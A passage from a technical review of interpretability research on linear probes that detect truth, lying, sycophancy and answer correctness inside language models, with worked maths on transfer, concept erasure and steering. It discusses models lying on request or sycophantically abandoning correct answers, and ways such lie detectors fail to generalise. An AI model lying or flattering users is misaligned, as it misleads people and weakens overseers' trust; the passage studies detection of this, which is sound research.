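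The expectation-inverted probe was trained on reversed labels, so if it had learned literal truth, it would rank ordinary statements almost perfectly in reverse, with an AUROC near 0. If it had learned whether a statement is what the user asked for, its AUROC would be near 1. The actual score of 0.28 is closer to the first case, so it does not by itself mean that the model's representation of truth reversed. However, transfer in the other direction gives about 0.55, which fits neither case. The request to play a dishonest person seems to change more than the sign of the truth direction.

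The joint probe cannot be detecting literal truth, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary conversation and below them after the request to be dishonest. It might instead detect whether a statement is what the user expects, or add up several features that each work in some of the domains.

The good transfer between kinds of truth also calls for caution, because negation may have raised the scores. In the four generated datasets, Gemini made the false claims out of true ones, often by inserting "not". Negation must therefore be more common among the false claims, and a probe could use it as a cue across kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data can contain spurious features. Bürger and colleagues avoided this problem by including true negated statements. Negation can't explain all of the transfer, because many false claims don't contain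 it and an AUROC of 0.99 leaves little room for error on them. Transfer also extended to the ethical data, where "This is not wrong" is often the correct verdict.

*Rift* (2026) trained lie detectors on questions from one subject, such as history, and tested them on the others. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. However, all the lies came from prompts that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that recognised the invitation would have scored just as well, so perfect transfer does not prove that there is a shared truth direction when the data for every subject also share a spurious feature.

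Failed transfer can also have such causes. The sycophancy data consist of answers to exam questions, while the other datasets contain simple statements, so they differ in format and difficulty as well as in the kind of lying. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts failed on counting tasks that involved no lying. Testing the truth probes on the same exam questions without the user's opinion would show how much of the drop is due to sycophancy.

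### Before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues looked for the origin of the gap by comparing chat models with their base models, which have only learned to predict text and have not yet been post-trained into assistants. They trained probes on the four generated datasets and tested them on sycophantic lying. AUROC was 0.74 for both Llama base models, compared with 0.62 for the chat version with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 8 billion. The two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily than in the main experiment.

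Post-training might have moved the direction for factual truth, the one for sycophancy, or both. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction for factual truth hardly changed in Llama-3.1-8B, and that probes trained on the base model still worked after post-training. If this holds for Ying and colleagues' data, post-training mostly moved the direction for sycophancy.

They suggest that the wider separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence for this is weak. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) trained two chat models to contradict users who were wrong. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, yet the AUROC of a sycophancy probe on ordinary false statements changed by at most 0.026. Sycophancy can therefore change a lot while the relation between the two directions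 stays almost the same.

Pandey's probes also transferred much better than those of Ying and colleagues. When trained on prompts in which a user states a right or wrong answer and tested on true and false statements, they had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest. Pandey explains this by saying that ordinary trained probes pick up features specific to one task, whereas the difference of means captures what the tasks share. That is plausible in general, but it can't fully explain this result, because Pandey's appendix describes the transferring probe as a logistic regression, not a difference of means.

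The labels probably matter more. Pandey took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and labeled them by whether the user's claim was false. Ying and colleagues took activations from the reply and labeled them by whether the model abandoned its original answer. A model could represent a user's false claim much like any other false statement and still represent abandoning its own answer differently. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that give up correct answers, which is closer to what Ying and colleagues studied, and also found little overlap with known truth directions. Pandey attributes that result to differences in prompt format.

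### Comparing directions by the scores they produce

Ordinary cosine similarity between the probes explained only part of the transfer pattern. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variation lies along fewer than 100 or 200 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores, so two probes can differ greatly there and still classify examples similarly.

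Ying and colleagues therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probe directions u and v and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

If Σ is the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis cosine equals the ordinary cosine. The vectors u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the data have a variance of 1 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second, with no correlation between them, then uᵀΣv = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and both uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv equal 1.01. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98. It is high because the probes differ only on the second axis, where the data barely vary.

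The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same examples. The numerator uᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores u·h and v·h over the test data, and the terms under the root are the variances of those scores.

When one probe was trained on the test domain and the other came from elsewhere, this similarity predicted the second probe's AUROC with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In their follow-up paper, Ying and colleagues explained why the relation is nearly linear. Let s be the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio in the new domain. If the domain's own best probe separates the classes very widely, the Mahalanobis cosine is about s/√(4 + s²), while AUROC is Φ(s/√2) as before.

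| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine both rise steeply around s = 0 and flatten out for large s. Their curves have nearly the same shape, so over most of the range AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the cosine. An AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.39.

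The linear fit is weaker with other choices of reference direction or covariance. Using the difference of means as the reference direction lowered R² to 0.79, and using the within-class covariance lowered it to 0.83. Keeping only the variance of each axis, without the correlations between axes, lowered it to 0.44.

The explanation that Ying and colleagues draw from this geometry is closer to a restatement of the transfer results, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with a good classifier's will nearly always be a good classifier too. The measure is more useful as a warning about the ordinary cosine, since two truth probes at right angles may still give almost the same answers. This matters for the claim, discussed in the next section, that the directions for answer correctness are orthogonal across tasks.

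### Removing directions to see what remains

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by removing information from the activations and training new probes on what remained. They used two existing concept erasure methods, which researchers also use to remove attributes such as gender for fairness.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It repeats three steps:

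1. Train a linear probe for the concept and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h)w, so that nothing varies along w any more.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, and continue until probes no longer beat chance or one has enough directions.

Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the concept in a single step. *LEACE* (2023) starts from the condition that the activations should have zero covariance with the label, and finds the smallest change that achieves this. For a concept with two values, zero covariance means that both classes have the same mean. If δ is the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, the general formula restated in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reduces to

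h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is the activation's score along Fisher's direction, scaled so that the two classes differ by 1 on average. LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ, which makes the class means equal. Afterwards, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. This guarantee does not fully extend to ranking because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, scores with equal means can still have an AUROC different from 0.5.

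INLP usually needs several rounds because it deletes the probe's direction, which can differ from the direction between the class means. Suppose the means differ by (3, 0.5) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. Fisher's direction is then (3, 50), almost entirely along the second axis, where there is little noise. Deleting it leaves most of the difference along the first axis, so a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.98. INLP therefore finds two orthogonal "truth directions", even though the mean activations of true and false statements differ along only one. LEACE would remove the whole difference in one step.

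For this reason, the number of accurate INLP directions does not measure how many separate encodings of truth a model has. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) makes a related criticism of INLP as a way to remove gender from word representations. Projecting out the difference of means once removed gender about as well as many rounds of INLP, and after the first eight rounds, projecting out random directions had much the same effect as continuing INLP. Ying and colleagues know that INLP is not the best tool for erasure and chose it because they wanted a series of accurate directions.

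Their own procedure, Stratified INLP, applies it in stages:

1. Pool all domains and run INLP for several rounds. The resulting directions have to work for the mixture as a whole, so they should be general.
2. Project these directions out of all activations.
3. Repeat the procedure with groups of domains that still share information, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. Run INLP on each domain alone, using what remains. The resulting directions should be specific to that domain.

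The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four, each orthogonal to the others, also worked well across domains. After the researchers removed the general and group directions, most single-domain directions were still accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

So a domain contains linear information about its labels that doesn't help in other domains, much as Bürger and colleagues found for topics. It's harder to say whether that information concerns truth. If Gemini altered logical claims in a consistent way that it didn't use for fictional ones, that would also give an accurate direction that fails elsewhere. The procedure is more likely to find such directions because it first removes everything that several domains have in common.

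Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, then retrained the probes. All probes fell to chance on the erased domain. This is expected, because once true and false statements have the same mean activation, they have the same mean score along any direction, however general. The more informative result is that probes trained and tested on each of the other domains remained nearly perfect. If the class difference in another domain had been a multiple of δ, LEACE would have erased it too. The class differences must therefore point in different directions, even between domains whose probes transfer to each other with an AUROC close to 1.

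Transfer between the remaining domains now failed for some pairs and still worked for others, depending on which domain had been erased. To summarise this pattern, Ying and colleagues assumed that two domains' transfer score above chance is the sum of contributions from all the subspaces they share. They then looked for a small set of subspaces that reproduces the scores before and after erasure. Most of the weight went to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all domains or to subspaces specific to one domain. The model is only approximate, because AUROC levels off near 1 and contributions to it don't simply add. It also doesn't allow negative contributions, so it can't represent transfer below chance.

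### Steering with general and specific directions

To test whether a model uses its general and specific truth directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark with checked answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much more probable the model found the correct one:

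diff = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

They then added a fixed multiple of a truth direction at layer 15 and recorded the change in diff. For this experiment they obtained one general direction and 14 specific ones from the truth datasets, the sycophancy data and several older collections of facts.

The specific directions raised diff by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to the odds in favour of the correct answer rising by about 5% or falling by about 7%. The changes in diff were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. So steering strengthened knowledge the model already had and did little to correct its mistakes. The effective specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the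 general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

This comparison is not enough to conclude that the model ignores its general truth direction. As Ying and colleagues point out, SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, which matches the data behind most of the specific directions. The general direction was also fitted to the sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered diff even more than the general one did. A general direction trained only on factual domains might have helped. The comparison also includes only one general direction.

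Ying and colleagues offer another explanation in their discussion. The general direction could be a superposition, or sum, of specific directions. A probe can use this sum even though the model relies only on the specific directions. If so, a joint probe can succeed even if the model has no general representation of truth.

### What a joint probe can show

Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer alone doesn't show that the encodings are separate. In the two-environment example at the start, A and B shared a direction, but the best probe from A still gave reversed answers in B.

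Inferring a common encoding from a successful joint probe is also unreliable. Suppose there are k domains, and the class means in domain i differ by δ_i. These differences are mutually orthogonal and all have length L, so the domains have no direction in common. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The best probe for each domain then has an SNR of L/σ in that domain, but an SNR of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5 in every other domain.

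Now take the sum of all the differences as a joint direction:

w = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_k

In domain i, the class means differ along w by w·δ_i = L², because all the other products are zero. The length of w is L√k, so the scores have a standard deviation of σL√k. The SNR is therefore

L² / (σL√k) = (L/σ) / √k

The joint probe separates the classes in every domain, but its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is lower than that of a single-domain probe by a factor of √k. With ten domains and an SNR of 10 in each, the joint probe has an SNR of 3.2 and an AUROC of 0.99. Such a model has no general representation of truth, yet single-domain probes would be near-perfect within their own domain and at chance in the others, and the joint probe would be near-perfect in all of them.

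Activations with thousands of dimensions leave plenty of room for this. In the follow-up paper, Ying and colleagues estimated SNRs of 88 to 478 for the best probes on the ten truth and lying datasets. Those estimates are surely inflated, since most of the datasets have far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, but an SNR of 10 would be enough.

A joint direction can exist even when transfer is below chance. For two domains whose differences have equal length and cosine c, a probe along the sum of the differences has √((1 + c)/2) times the SNR of each domain's own best probe. For A and B, c = −0.6, so the factor is 0.45 and the SNR falls from 4.47 to 2, as found above. With two domains, a joint direction is impossible only when the differences are exactly opposite.

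Probes for the five kinds of truth transfer to one another, so these kinds are unlike the k unrelated domains. The joint probe was meant to show that sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying belong with the rest despite poor transfer, but it would be expected to succeed even if it only added up separate directions. The same limitation applies to the general directions in the first stage of Stratified INLP, because they also come from probes trained on all domains at once.

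A better test is to leave one domain out of the joint training. If the differences are all at right angles, the sum of the other domains' differences has an SNR of 0 on the domain left out. Any component the differences share should carry over to that domain. Ying and colleagues do not report this test for their kinds of truth and lying, and they caution that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

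We can also work out how performance on a new domain should depend on the number of training domains. Let each difference be δ_i = g + s_i, where g is common to all and the s_i are equally long and at right angles to g and to one another. As before, ν is the squared length of the specific part over that of the shared part. Averaging the differences over k training domains leaves g intact and shrinks the specific parts. On a new domain the SNR is

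(‖g‖/σ) / √(1 + ν/k)

For ‖g‖/σ = 1 and ν = 4, a probe trained on a single domain is 59% accurate on a new one. Training on 41 domains raises this to 68%, close to the 69% limit for a probe that uses only g. A probe trained on the new domain would be 87% accurate. More examples from the same domains only make the estimates of the δ_i more precise, so beyond a certain point accuracy on a new domain depends on how varied the training data is.

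### Training on forty datasets

Two years earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had run an experiment of this kind in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, including question answering, summarisation and sentence completion, each with correct and incorrect answers. The incorrect answers were wrong options from multiple-choice tests, altered facts or plausible falsehoods written by a language model. The probes used activations from selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Most results are for LLaMA2-7B-chat.

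They first trained a logistic probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on new TruthfulQA questions and averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other types.

| Training data | Logistic probe | Difference of means |
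|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 14 other types of task | 69% | 70% |
| also other datasets of the same type | 71% | 70% |
| also the test dataset itself | 79% | 72% |

Accuracy rose as Liu and colleagues trained on more types of task, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The formula predicts this pattern if the datasets share a component and differ in the rest. Because the probes weren't trained on the test tasks, this result is better evidence for a shared direction than the success of a joint probe trained on every domain. The shared component looks modest, though. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy. Liu and colleagues report accuracy and not AUROC, so some of the remaining errors may come from thresholds that didn't transfer. The model also can't represent an answer as correct if it hasn't learned the answer, which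 limits any probe.

The last two rows of the table show how much a joint probe can gain from the specific parts. Adding the test dataset to the training data raised the logistic probe's accuracy by about eight points on average, and by far more in some cases, such as from 66% to 90% on XSum, a collection of news summaries. The difference of means gained only about two points on average. One more dataset among nearly 50 hardly changes the mean, whereas logistic regression can put weight on features that help with that dataset alone. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is a logistic regression tested on domains from its own training data, so it corresponds to the last row.

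Liu and colleagues' datasets contain errors, not deliberate deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 types of deception in Google's Gemma 2 9B. In 8 of the 16 cases, the probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it. Random rankings would produce 3 such cases on average, so the probes pick up something specific to their type. But for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many other probes also did well, which suggests that these types share a signal with the rest.

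## Whether the model's own answer is correct

In most of the experiments so far, the model processed statements it had not written. A probe that warns of mistakes has to classify answers the model has just generated. The model may represent a false statement in a dataset as obviously false. But when it gives a wrong answer, it has assigned that answer a high enough probability, either because it represents a false claim as true or because it guessed. If it represents the claim as true, the activations may look just like those for a correct answer. If it guessed, a probe may detect its uncertainty, which predicts correctness but isn't the same thing.

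The labels also depend on the model, since two models get different questions wrong. Many experiments combine features of testing statements and testing the model's own answers. In these experiments, researchers put a question and a ready-made answer in the prompt and take the activation at the end of the answer. The model reads the answer as it would a statement, but the label records whether the answer is correct for that question.

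### Seven tasks and seven directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the answers that three models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave to seven sets of questions. NQ, SimpleQA and TriviaQA test general knowledge, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple mathematical word problems, and GSM8K contains harder ones. A language model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The probes were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B and use activations from the last layer at the marker that ends the answer. Results were similar for another layer, another position and the other two models.

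Probes trained on the three general-knowledge tasks transferred to one another's tasks, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer well to other subjects. For most pairs of training and test tasks, AUROC was substantially lower than for a probe trained on the test task. The cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5, although it exceeded 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ.

Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which seems too strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe at cosine c to the task's own best direction has c times that direction's signal-to-noise ratio. If the task's own probe has an AUROC of 0.85, a transferred probe at a cosine of 0.5 would then have an AUROC of 0.70.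 That is a large loss, but the two directions still have a good deal in common. Cosine similarity also explained only 35% of the variance in how much AUROC fell, so much of the transfer pattern depends on something else. The Mahalanobis cosine would be a natural measure to try here, since Ying and colleagues found that it predicts transfer much better.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which minimise the usual logistic loss plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights. This added term sets many weights to exactly zero. The coordinates with nonzero weights are the probe's support. Sparse probes were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but for most pairs of tasks their supports overlapped by less than 15%. The overlap between TriviaQA and NQ was above 30%.

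However, probes with disjoint supports can still measure the same signal. Suppose a signal c with variance 1 appears on two axes, as h₁ = c + e₁ and h₂ = c + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with variance 0.1. A sparse probe needs only one of these axes, and small differences between training sets can determine which one it uses. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have disjoint supports and a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. Interpreting an overlap of 15% therefore requires knowing the overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate halves of the same task's data, which Azizian and colleagues don't report.

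### Training on several tasks at once

A linear probe trained on six tasks also scored substantially lower on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then used data from the seventh task to fit a probe restricted to weighted sums of the other six tasks' directions. This probe still did worse than an unrestricted one, so the seventh task's direction lies partly outside the space the other six span.

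That result rules out a single direction that is best for every task, but not a shared component. Even if the tasks share a component, the probe would fall short on the seventh task because the other six directions lack the part specific to it. A score on the seventh task that stays above chance and rises as training includes more tasks would be evidence of a shared component.

One of their results even suggests that the directions partly overlap. When they added the seven probes' weights, the resulting probe did about as well as one trained on all seven tasks, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. They take this as evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added, but directions with positive cosines reinforce each other. Adding orthogonal directions dilutes each one. By the calculation in the previous section, adding seven of them would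 lower the AUROC on a task from 0.85, with its own probe, to 0.65. A slight loss therefore means either that the directions partly overlap or that activations within one task hardly vary along the other tasks' directions.

Perhaps a single linear probe is just too simple, and a more flexible classifier could switch between directions. To test this, Azizian and colleagues trained a mixture of 16 probes on six tasks at a time. Each was a small two-layer neural network f_m, and a gating layer used the activation h to decide how much weight π_m(h) it received:

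score(h) = π₁(h)·f₁(h) + … + π₁₆(h)·f₁₆(h)

On the seventh task, the mixture did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. It did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, even when the researchers used that task to choose the mixture's training settings, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap.

A more likely explanation is that activations cluster by task. In two-dimensional plots, most tasks formed separate groups, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks. The gate can therefore lower its training loss by identifying the task and selecting the networks that fit it. A new task's activations form a cluster that wasn't in the training data, so the gate hasn't been trained to select networks for it, and none of the networks has learned that task's direction. Clustering alone doesn't explain why a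 linear probe ranks answers badly, though, because a constant shift moves the threshold without changing the ranking within a task.

Some of the failure comes from thresholds. On left-out tasks, the ordinary probe accepted 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones on average. In a fifth of the tests, it accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which chooses the threshold on separate labelled data so that the share of wrong answers accepted should stay below a limit, here 30%. The standard version accepted 56% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. Moving the threshold within one task can't improve both numbers, so the better averages suggest that the ordinary threshold was too high for some tasks and too low for others. A version designed for new tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of correct ones.

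### Answers and programs from other sources

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also found small cosines, this time with supplied answers. They studied five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology questions in MMLU (a collection of exam questions), and TruthfulQA. They computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 questions, then answered new multiple-choice questions by choosing the option that scored highest along it.

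No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31 in any model, and most pairs were below 0.17. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use independent subspaces for different notions of correctness. But the ARC direction often worked on other tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest length-adjusted probability.

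| Direction and test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC direction on ARC | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| ARC direction on MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| ARC direction on MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| ARC direction on TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA direction on TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| ARC direction on HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

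In Qwen 1.5B, the absolute cosine similarity between the ARC and biology directions was below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology from 40.3% to 60.7%, while biology's own direction left it at 40.3%. The biology direction is probably a poor estimate, since MMLU typically provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for estimating a direction.

Estimation noise also lowers the cosine. Suppose two tasks' true directions have cosine c, and each estimate adds independent noise spread over many dimensions. If ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the true direction, the cosine between the estimates is about

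c / √((1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂))

With ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 1, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only 0.5. The same applies to Azizian and colleagues' probes, although they had more data. Comparing probes from two halves of one task would show how high a cosine to expect.

The HellaSwag result is hard to interpret because directions computed on HellaSwag itself also lowered accuracy in Gemma and Llama. The method may simply not suit sentence completion. TruthfulQA is a clearer case of a mostly separate direction, because its own direction worked very well and the ARC direction added little.

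Armstrong and colleagues also tried the ARC direction on the model's own answers. The model generated five candidate answers to each TriviaQA question, and they used the direction to select one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Always choosing the best candidate would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the longer, freer format of the generated answers. Another possible reason is that the model already treated all five candidates as plausible.

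For computer programs, running tests provides more objective labels. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use external libraries. Each training pair consisted of a benchmark's reference solution and a failing program written by a language model. The researchers then used the direction to pick the correct program out of four, where guessing gives 25% accuracy.

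The experiments varied the prompt, the position of the activation and the method of computing the direction. Difference of means generally beat the direction of greatest variance on both benchmarks, but no prompt or position was consistently best. Averaging activations over the program worked better on BigCodeBench, and using the last position worked better on HumanEval. The next table shows accuracy for difference of means, averaged over models and the other choices.

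| Source of the training pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+, another set of Python tasks | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| tasks generated by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| reference solutions with one inserted fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The last row shows an attempt to remove spurious features. Ribeiro and colleagues made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing "+" with "−", and kept those that made the tests fail. The resulting direction separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench, but picked the correct program from the benchmark's own candidates less often than guessing would. The choice of layer was part of the problem, since choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy to 32.9%, but this was still far below 56.7%.

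Matched pairs therefore don't guarantee a general direction. A single fault may produce a local inconsistency in otherwise sound code, whereas a failed attempt can be consistent but solve the wrong problem. The 56.7% may also be inflated, because a probe could learn to tell reference solutions from programs written by a language model. Adding faulty programs that a language model had rewritten would let the direction pick up the same difference in style, but it left accuracy at 19.0%, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation.

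### Evidence for a common signal

For supplied answers, there is probably some correctness signal common to different tasks, although Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled. Liu and colleagues' probes had already reached about 70% accuracy on types of task they weren't trained on, and Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found larger gains from training on several datasets.

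Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model, when tested on SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (fact-checking). When probes were instead trained on three datasets and tested on one left out, AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.39 to 0.81. It stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in three older, smaller GPT-2 models, but these weren't instruction-tuned, so it's unclear whether size or training made the difference.

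Testing on a left-out dataset rules out that the probe is just a sum of unrelated directions, but the larger number of training datasets probably did not cause the improvement. In the model from the previous section, where all tasks share one component equally, going from one training task to three can raise the signal-to-noise ratio on a new task by at most a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7. In Qwen2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.66 to about 0.91, which corresponds to a factor of about 3. TruthfulQA is probably an unusual source, and the other datasets have more in common with one another than with it. Training probes on SciQ or FEVER alone would show how much of the gain comes from replacing TruthfulQA.

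Cho and colleagues also left HaluEval, a fifth dataset, out of these averages because its format is so different, but a general correctness detector would have to work on such formats too. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had an absolute cosine of 0.08.

### Correctness or the model's own judgement

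For a model's own answers, a direction may transfer because it tracks the model's confidence. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated confidence from correctness by looking for cases where they disagree. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about actors in films. Lu sampled eight answers per question and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The model then judged one right and one wrong answer to each question, and Lu kept only pairs where the model's probability that the answer was correct was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

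This gives four groups of answers. Let μ_c+ and μ_c− be the mean activations for correct answers that the model accepted and rejected, and μ_w+ and μ_w− those for wrong answers. Lu defined one direction for self-judgement and one for correctness:

w_judge = [(μ_c+ − μ_c−) + (μ_w+ − μ_w−)]/2

w_correct = [(μ_c+ − μ_w+) + (μ_c− − μ_w−)]/2

The test used only correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. The self-judgement direction transferred both ways between mathematics and films in all four models, ranking accepted answers above rejected ones with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44 for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which is below 0.5 and means it usually ranked the wrong answers higher. An ordinary difference of means, computed from correctness labels alone, also ranked the accepted wrong answers above the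 rejected correct ones.

It's tempting to conclude that the correctness direction reverses between tasks, but it also scored below 0.5 within a single task in seven of eight cases. The definitions show how this can happen. Subtracting the first direction from the second gives μ_c− − μ_w+, the difference between the two groups in the test. Along w_correct, the correct answers therefore score higher than the wrong ones by

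‖w_correct‖² − w_correct·w_judge

This is negative whenever the overlap with self-judgement exceeds the squared length of the correctness direction. So the reversed ranking means that w_correct still contains a lot of self-judgement, possibly because a yes-or-no judgement measures confidence only coarsely. Among the answers the model accepts, it may be more confident in the correct ones, so the difference between correct and wrong answers would still include confidence.

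Lu's results therefore support the existence of a common signal that predicts correctness, but suggest that it mostly represents the model's own assessment of its answer. Such a signal can flag low-confidence answers but is little help with high-confidence mistakes. The results don't settle whether another common signal tracks correctness beyond this assessment, especially as the sample includes only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

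To test whether tasks share a correctness signal beyond confidence, one could collect a model's own answers on many tasks, centre the activations within each task, and use LEACE to erase a graded measure of the model's confidence from them. One would then train a correctness probe on all tasks but one and test it on the task left out. An AUROC above 0.5 that rises with the number of training tasks would be good evidence of a shared signal. If the AUROC stayed at 0.5 while probes trained on each task alone still worked on the erased activations, the remaining correctness signals would be specific to their tasks. If those probes also failed, there would be no linear correctness signal left after the erasure.

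## The same word relation in different question formats and languages

Trivia and mathematics questions differ in subject, difficulty and the kinds of mistakes a model makes, so it is hard to tell why a correctness probe fails to transfer between them. Relations between words allow a cleaner comparison. For example, "hot" and "cold" are antonyms whether a prompt is in English or French, and whether it is open-ended or offers four options. Here, the environments are question formats and languages, and the concept is the relation the model has to apply.

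The vectors in this case come from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model usually continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. The model's activation at the last position should therefore contain information about the relation.

### Vectors that make a model perform a task

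Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the outputs of attention heads. They selected heads by their effect on the answer:

1. For each head, average its output at the last position over many prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the relation, and record the probability of the correct answer.
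3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace this one head's output with the average from step 1. The rise in probability is the head's causal effect.
4. Average the effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest values.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs. Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

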